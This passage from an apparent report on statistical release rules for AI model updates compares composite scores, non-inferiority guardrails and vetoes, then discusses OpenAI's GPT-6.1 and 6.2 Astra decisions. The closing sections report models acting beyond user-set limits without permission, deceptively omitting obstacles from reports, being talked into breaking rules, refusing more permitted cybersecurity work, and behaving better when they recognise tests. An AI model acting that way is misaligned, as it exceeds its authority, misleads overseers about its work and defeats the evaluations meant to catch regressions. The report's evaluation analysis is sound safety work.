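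The change from each update may also be too small to notice. If the sycophancy rate starts at 5% and rises by 1 percentage point per update, a test with 1,000 answers from each version would detect the first rise only about 16% of the time. After three such updates, a test of the same size would detect the difference between the first and latest versions about 78% of the time. A developer who only compares neighbouring versions might see a series of non-significant changes.

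### Biocreep in clinical trials

Clinical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. Gladstone and Vach (2014) describe it in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the control for the next generation of non-inferiority trials, so treatments gradually become less effective. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* gives an illustration with four successive trials, each using the previous winner as its control, in which the new treatments are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% less effective than the original standard of care.

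Such a chain is more likely when participants switch arms. According to the same article, if 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment, the two arms look more alike, and the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A noisy grader also makes two model versions look more alike.

*Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the concern of biocreep in stents and replacement valves that manufacturers test only against earlier generations, but this risk is not evidence that biocreep has happened. In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) used simulations to find out when biocreep would occur. Each simulated chain began with a trial of an effective drug against placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. A new drug had to keep at least half the current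 standard's estimated benefit, and it became the next standard if its estimated benefit was higher. They ran 1,000 chains for each combination of assumptions.

Biocreep was rare when each drug worked equally well from one trial to the next. Under most assumptions, no chain approved a drug with almost no effect, and the highest rate under any assumption was 6%. The rate rose to as much as 16% when the share of patients who could respond to this class of drug fell steadily from trial to trial. Larger trials reduced biocreep but didn't eliminate it.

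In the chains that eventually approved an ineffective drug, the first trial had tended to overestimate the original drug's benefit, which made the later standard too easy to meet. The researchers also drew each new drug's effect from a range centred slightly below the current standard's effect, which in one setting raised the share of chains that approved an ineffective drug from zero to 23%. Model updates resemble this setup more closely, since developers often build a new version from the last one and its faults can carry over.

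Gladstone and Vach studied the question using the margins in 174 actual trials. They assumed that 69% of new treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the control, usually by a small amount. On that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56% chance of being worse. Nobody can observe the 69% directly, but the result shows that passing a wide margin is weak evidence that a treatment is no worse than the control.

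In biocreep, the non-inferiority rule allows a small loss in each trial, so a direct trial of the last drug against the first would show that the last one is worse. In the sycophancy example, however, each loss comes with a larger weighted gain, and comparing the last version directly with the first produces the most favourable verdict of all.

### Comparing every version with a fixed reference

The usual remedy for biocreep is to keep the original treatment as a reference point. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* proposes testing all the candidate lengths of an antibiotic course in one trial, so that no shorter course becomes the control for the next.

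A developer can do the equivalent by keeping one old version, with its settings, and comparing every new version with it. This is easier than in medicine, where patients and other care change between trials, because the developer can run both versions on today's prompts and give the answers to the same grader. Reusing the old version's scores from a year ago would lose that advantage.

A fixed reference also removes circles, because each version gets one number, its net benefit against the reference, and the developer can put those numbers in order. But the order depends on which version is the reference. For Thomsen's three arms, the net benefits in percentage points are:

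| Reference | A | B | C | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −11 | +11 | C, A, B |
| B | +11 | 0 | −11 | A, B, C |
| C | −11 | +11 | 0 | B, C, A |
| All three pooled | 0 | 0 | 0 | three-way tie |

*Nonparametric MANOVA in Mann-Whitney effects* (2017) describes the pooled approach, which compares every group with the average of all the groups' distributions. This approach gives the most sensible answer here, but the reference changes whenever the developer adds a version. If a second copy of C joined the pool, B would move ahead of A even though neither had changed. Gordienko and colleagues found the same weakness in rankings based on average rank. On 44 of the 57 HELM MMLU subjects, adding one model reversed the order of two others.

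An old reference also becomes too easy to beat. Suppose version 5 in the sycophancy example fails 8% of tasks and stays at 20% sycophancy. It is worse than version 4 on task failure and no better on sycophancy, but it still beats version 1 by 0.7 points. A developer therefore needs to compare each version with its predecessor as well. Even winning both comparisons doesn't rule out circles, because A, B and C could all beat a much weaker reference while B beats A, C beats B and A beats C.

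Comparing each version with version 1 does not make a ranked composite any better at showing a regression, so it helps only if the developer also compares the dimensions separately. Sycophancy rises by 5 points with each update, so it is 15 points higher in version 4 than in version 1. With a non-inferiority margin of 6 points and a large enough test, all three updates would pass against their predecessors, but version 3 would already fail against version 1.

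That limit holds only until the developer adopts a newer reference, because the margin is then measured from the new reference's sycophancy rate. A developer who changed the reference every year could accept up to 6 more points of sycophancy each year without exceeding the margin.

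## Combining a composite with separate checks before release

A developer who uses a ranked composite and also tests each dimension separately needs a way to turn several results into one decision. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024) describe in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* how Spotify does this for changes to its product. They recommend a decision rule that states in full which results will lead to which decision, and they warn that without one, teams in the same company can end up applying different standards.

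The table applies five release rules to the invented update, in which severe harm fell from 2% to 1% of answers, task failure fell from 20% to 15%, and sycophancy rose from 5% to 10%. The developer has 4,000 answers from each version. It counts a composite as favouring the new version only if the 95% confidence interval for the net benefit lies above zero. Its non-inferiority margins are 2 percentage points for sycophancy and task failure, and 0.5 points for severe harm.

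| Release the new version if | Result with 4,000 answers each | Decision | Decision with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The composite favours it | Net benefit +2.4 (+0.5 to +4.3) | Release | Release |
| The composite favours it and a reviewer accepts the results for every component | Net benefit as above; sycophancy up 5.0 (3.9 to 6.1) | Up to the reviewer | Up to the reviewer |
| The composite favours it and every dimension passes a non-inferiority test | Sycophancy up 5.0 (3.9 to 6.1), margin 2 | Do not release | Do not release |
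| Severe harm passes a non-inferiority test and a composite of the other two dimensions favours it | Harm down 1.0 (0.5 to 1.5); net benefit +1.5 (−0.4 to +3.3) | Do not release | Release |
| The composite favours it whichever of task failure and sycophancy comes second | Lowest net benefit +0.3, lower bound −1.6 | Do not release | Release |

Three of the rules block the update, but only the one with a margin for sycophancy blocks it because of sycophancy. The other two block it because 4,000 answers are too few to establish a small net benefit, so the update would pass them in a larger test.

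### Releasing on the composite alone

Using the composite alone is the simplest rule, and it gives the developer little scope to change the criteria after seeing the results. It suits a developer who would accept any regression outweighed by gains elsewhere in the hierarchy. In the invented update, the rule would allow a sycophancy rate of up to about 13.5%, although nobody chose that limit.

The rule also doesn't suit some updates well, such as a cheaper version meant only to be no worse overall than the old one. Showing this requires a non-inferiority margin for the composite itself. In 2024 Pocock and colleagues wrote that methods for using the win ratio in non-inferiority trials were still in development. They called choosing a suitable margin a key step and planned a separate publication on it.

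Ties make that choice difficult. A margin of 0.9 for the win ratio allows a net benefit as low as −4.7 percentage points if 10% of pairs tie, but only −0.1 points if 98% tie. Setting the margin on the net benefit instead would avoid this problem, but gains on some dimensions could still offset a large regression on another.

### Reporting every component

Medical advice fairly consistently favours examining a composite's components as well as its overall result. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on multiple endpoints, the outcomes by which a trial judges a treatment, advises investigators to analyse the components because a treatment can worsen a serious one while improving milder ones, so that the composite still looks favourable. Pocock and colleagues want the net benefit for each tier reported beside the overall figure. Thomsen and colleagues think the need is especially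 strong for hierarchical composites, because these can combine a wider range of outcomes than ordinary ones. They point out that a large win ratio due to slower loss of kidney function does not mean the same as an equally large one due to longer survival.

A developer can report a tier's result either as its contribution to the net benefit, which counts only the pairs that tied on every higher tier, or as the plain difference between the versions across all their answers. In the invented update, sycophancy contributes −3.4 points to the net benefit, although its rate rose by 5 points. The contributions explain the composite's verdict but understate regressions on the lower tiers. Pocock and colleagues give both kinds of figure for three of their trials, and a developer should do the same.

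The weakness of this rule is that the reviewer still has to decide what to do about a bad component, and may excuse it after seeing a favourable verdict. Components can also look bad by chance. If an update leaves 20 independent dimensions unchanged, the probability that at least one appears significantly worse is about 40%. Reviewers may reject a harmless update if they don't know this, or use it to dismiss a real regression as noise. Setting a margin for each dimension in advance removes much of the reviewer's discretion.

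### Guardrails on protected dimensions

Companies that run online experiments call the outcomes they want to protect guardrail metrics. Under the basic rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe, a company releases a change only if at least one success metric is significantly better and every guardrail metric passes a non-inferiority test. In their example, a change is meant to increase the time people spend listening to music. Time spent on podcasts is a guardrail, because the company would not want the extra music to replace podcasts.

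A ranked composite could serve as the success metric for a model update, with the behaviour dimensions as guardrails. If a company tests several success metrics separately and accepts an improvement on any one of them, it has several chances of being misled by luck, so Schultzberg and colleagues divide the permitted error rate among the metrics. A single composite needs no such division, but it isn't always the more sensitive test. In the invented update, the fall in task failure is 5.9 standard errors from zero, whereas the net benefit is 2.5 standard errors from zero because the rise in sycophancy lowers it.

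The guardrails don't need a stricter significance level either, however many there are. As in the worst-case test over several hierarchies, every test has to succeed, so adding guardrails never makes it easier to release a version with an unacceptable regression.

A long list of tests still rejects many harmless updates. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it will pass all ten only 11% of the time. To keep the overall chance of a correct release at 80% or more, Schultzberg and colleagues divide the 20% risk of a wrong rejection among the guardrails and the success test. If the risk is split equally among ten guardrails and one composite, each test needs a 98.2% chance of passing. The 80% minimum holds even when the dimensions are related, because the total risk is at most the sum of the separate risks.

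Spotify's full rule also requires that no metric be significantly worse, even within its margin, and that the experiment pass validity checks. The first condition matters in large tests. With 20,000 answers from each version, a rise in sycophancy from 5% to 6% has a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 1.4 points. The interval is above zero and below the 2-point margin, so the new version is significantly more sycophantic but still passes the non-inferiority test. Blocking such updates would stop small regressions from accumulating over a series, at least when the test is large enough to detect them, but it would also block some updates whose benefits justify a 1-point rise.

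One of the validity checks is whether the two groups of users have the sizes that random assignment should produce. A developer could similarly check whether the grader failed to return a usable grade more often for one version than for the other.

Schultzberg and colleagues also discuss using one overall metric instead, which experimenters call an overall evaluation criterion. They say that developing a good one takes long research and strong agreement within a company, that a single metric may not suit a varied business, and that a complicated formula makes results hard to understand. Such metrics also usually leave out some outcomes that should not get worse. These objections apply to a ranked composite, although its hierarchy is easier to explain than a weighted formula.

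The main objection to guardrails is that no gain elsewhere can make up for a loss beyond the margin. Suppose an update cuts severe harm from 2% of answers to 0.1% but raises sycophancy from 5% to 8%. Many people would want that version released, but the sycophancy guardrail would block it. The developer could try to fix the sycophancy first, while users kept the more harmful version. It could also allow exceptions, but it would need to state in advance who can grant them and on what grounds. Otherwise, reviewers could excuse a failed guardrail as they could a bad result on any other component.

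### What the checks cost

A non-inferiority test needs enough answers to show that any regression is smaller than the margin. If both versions truly have the same failure rate $p$, the number of answers needed from each version is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,2p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

Here $m$ is the margin, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of passing. For a sycophancy rate of 5% and a margin of 2 points, the formula gives about 1,470 answers from each version. The stricter 95% interval in the first table corresponds to a one-sided 2.5% level and would need about 1,860. With the 4,000 answers in the example, an unchanged version would pass the sycophancy check about 98% of the time.

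The price depends heavily on the dimension. The last column assumes ten guardrails and one composite, each with a 98.2% chance of passing.

| Protected dimension | Rate in both versions | Margin (points) | Answers per version, one check | Answers per version, one of ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 5% | 2 | 1,470 | 3,320 |
| Task failure | 20% | 2 | 4,950 | 11,180 |
| Severe harm | 2% | 0.5 | 9,690 | 21,900 |
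| Rare severe harm | 0.1% | 0.1 | 12,350 | 27,900 |

The answer counts in a column don't need to be added together, because graders can judge the same answer on every dimension if the prompts suit them all. The test needs only as many answers as the dimension that requires the most. Protecting ten dimensions like sycophancy takes 2.3 times as many answers as protecting one. But grading costs multiply, because each answer needs ten judgements.

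An update that is slightly worse but still acceptable is harder to clear. If sycophancy truly rises from 5% to 6%, the developer needs about 6,400 answers from each version for an 80% chance of showing that the rise is below 2 points. A developer who tests far fewer answers would reject many such updates.

### How much data a strict order can save

Checking every dimension can take far more data than choosing by a strict order of priority. *When More Objectives Make Identification Easier* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing between options with several measured qualities. A lexicographic choice compares options on the most important quality and moves to the next only if they tie exactly. A Pareto check looks for an option that is at least as good on every quality and better on at least one.

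They assume measurements with normally distributed noise of equal size on every quality. The amount of data then depends on how far the true differences between two options are from a situation in which the answer would change. The shorter this distance, the harder it is to be sure of the answer:

$$T=\frac{8}{\text{distance}^2}$$

The expected number of samples is roughly $T$ times the logarithm of $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of a wrong answer. This approximation is accurate only when $\delta$ is very small.

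Suppose one option is better by 1 unit on every quality except the last, where it is better by only 0.1. The lexicographic choice and the Pareto check both select it. The lexicographic choice would change only if the first difference, which is 1, were reversed, so $T$ is 8. The Pareto check would change if the last difference, which is 0.1, were reversed, so $T$ is 800. The lexicographic choice therefore needs 1% as much data as the Pareto check. In general, if the last difference is $\varepsilon$, the share is $\varepsilon^2$, which can be arbitrarily small.

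The lexicographic choice is quicker because it ignores the last quality. If that quality were sycophancy, the choice would be just as quick and just as favourable to the new version even if that version were much more sycophantic. A developer who wants to detect that regression still has to collect the data that would reveal it.

A non-inferiority margin also reduces the number of answers needed. Suppose the new version is sycophantic in 4.9% of answers and the old one in 5%. At the same significance level and power as before, showing that the new version is better would take about 580,000 answers from each version, while showing that it isn't worse by more than 2 percentage points would take about 1,320. Guardrails require the second kind of evidence, so a tiny difference between versions doesn't make them impractical.

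When the options conflict, the Pareto check can need less data than the lexicographic choice. If each option is better on five of ten qualities, all by the same amount, the lexicographic choice needs five times as much data. The Pareto check can quickly establish that neither option is better on everything, because that conclusion would change only if one option lost all five of its advantages. Xue and colleagues find that ratings of real language models rarely show such a balanced conflict. The result also doesn't determine which version the developer should choose, so it is useful only as an early warning that the update involves a trade-off.

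The lexicographic choice is stricter than the win ratio because it compares the options' averages, which are almost never exactly equal. The win ratio compares individual answers, many of which tie on the top tier, so lower tiers still affect the result. Xue's figures are therefore an upper limit on what ranking can save, and a win ratio would usually save less.

### A veto on the gravest harm

Developers may want to put a separate check on the one dimension where they would accept no trade-off, and use a composite for the rest. If that check worked as a veto, it would block the earlier variation of the update, in which severe harm rose from 2% to 6% but the new version still won on the full composite.

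A separate check on severe harm does nothing for sycophancy in the invented update. Severe harm improved, so the update passes the check, and the decision then rests on a composite of task failure and sycophancy. Its net benefit is +1.5 points, with an interval of −0.4 to +3.3. The update fails with 4,000 answers from each version because removing severe harm from the composite also removes its 1 point of benefit. With 10,000 answers from each version, the interval would be about +0.3 to +2.6 and the developer would release the update. If severe harm had a veto and also stayed in the composite, the update would pass with 4,000.

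A developer also has to decide what happens when there is too little evidence about the gravest harm. One version of the veto blocks an update only if the harm is significantly worse. Another blocks it unless the update passes a non-inferiority test for that harm. In the earlier example, severe harm rose from 0.1% to 0.3% of answers. With 4,000 test answers from each version, the first veto would miss that rise and let the update through about half the time. With a margin of 0.1 percentage points, the second would nearly always block the update, but it would also block an unchanged version more than half the time. The developer can reduce both errors by collecting more data on that harm or using prompts chosen to provoke it, though results from such prompts don't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

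*Test Before You Deploy* proposes a similar system for companies that build products on another company's model. Such a company writes "production contracts" that set measurable requirements for each kind of risk, then tests the updated model on a group of prompts for each risk. If any group misses its threshold, a "compatibility gate" triggers a review. The paper's example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of tests on database code, produce correctly formatted data every time, and commit no security violations.

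These are absolute thresholds, whereas a non-inferiority margin is relative to an earlier version. An absolute threshold doesn't move when a company adopts a new reference version, so it prevents the gradual loosening that can happen over a series of updates. It is worse at detecting a large fall that stays above the minimum. An update that lowered the pass rate from 99.9% to 95.5% would be acceptable, even though the new version would fail 45 times as often.

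A requirement of zero violations is also hard to verify with a small test. Zero violations in 125 independent answers (25 prompts with five answers each) are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. The paper's trial ran 25 prompts three to five times each, and some prompts passed in one run and failed in another. The paper describes its thresholds as intuitive and leaves their calibration to future research, so it supports using separate gates more than it supports any particular threshold.

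Requiring the composite to favour the update under every acceptable hierarchy of outcomes keeps a favourable verdict from depending on a disputed order. The composite can still hide a regression, as it would here with enough data. This requirement can therefore replace the ordinary composite in a rule with guardrails, but the guardrails are still needed.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update of its most advanced model that it had planned for October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new version was better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before a task was finished, but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe.

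Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorization and communication with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorized actions.

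A composite that ranked task completion above these failings might have favoured GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI instead treated particular failings as reasons to stop the release, as it had promised after the GPT-4o episode of 2025. The decision resembles a guardrail or a veto, but the reports don't include the test scores or the threshold. Managers could equally have made the judgement after seeing all the results.

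On November 17, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as more efficient at difficult tasks and better at following users' directions in documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports on safety tests and includes a section entitled "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, quoted in Zvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

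OpenAI also found in early tests that the new models were easier to persuade to break their rules, and then adjusted the limits at which they refuse, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The company was still investigating why the models omitted obstacles. It had also tightened the default restrictions on risky cybersecurity requests, and acknowledged that the models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted work in that field. The tighter restrictions had therefore made the models worse at legitimate tasks.

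Inaccurate reporting to the user helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but a similar regression did not stop the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The later regression may have been smaller, or OpenAI may have thought the model's other improvements outweighed it. Without a published margin, outsiders can't tell which. The November release seems closer to the second rule in the table, in which a developer reports the bad components and a reviewer accepts them.

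The report on GPT-6.2 Astra found that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was in a test, which is a problem for every rule. Zvi argues that tests will become more misleading over time, so similar scores across versions imply a decline. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, a separate check can miss a regression as easily as a composite can. Suppose the new version in the invented update recognized half of its test prompts and was never sycophantic when it did. Its true sycophancy rate would still be 10%, but the test would show 5%, the same as the old version's, so it would pass the non-inferiority check about 98% of the time.
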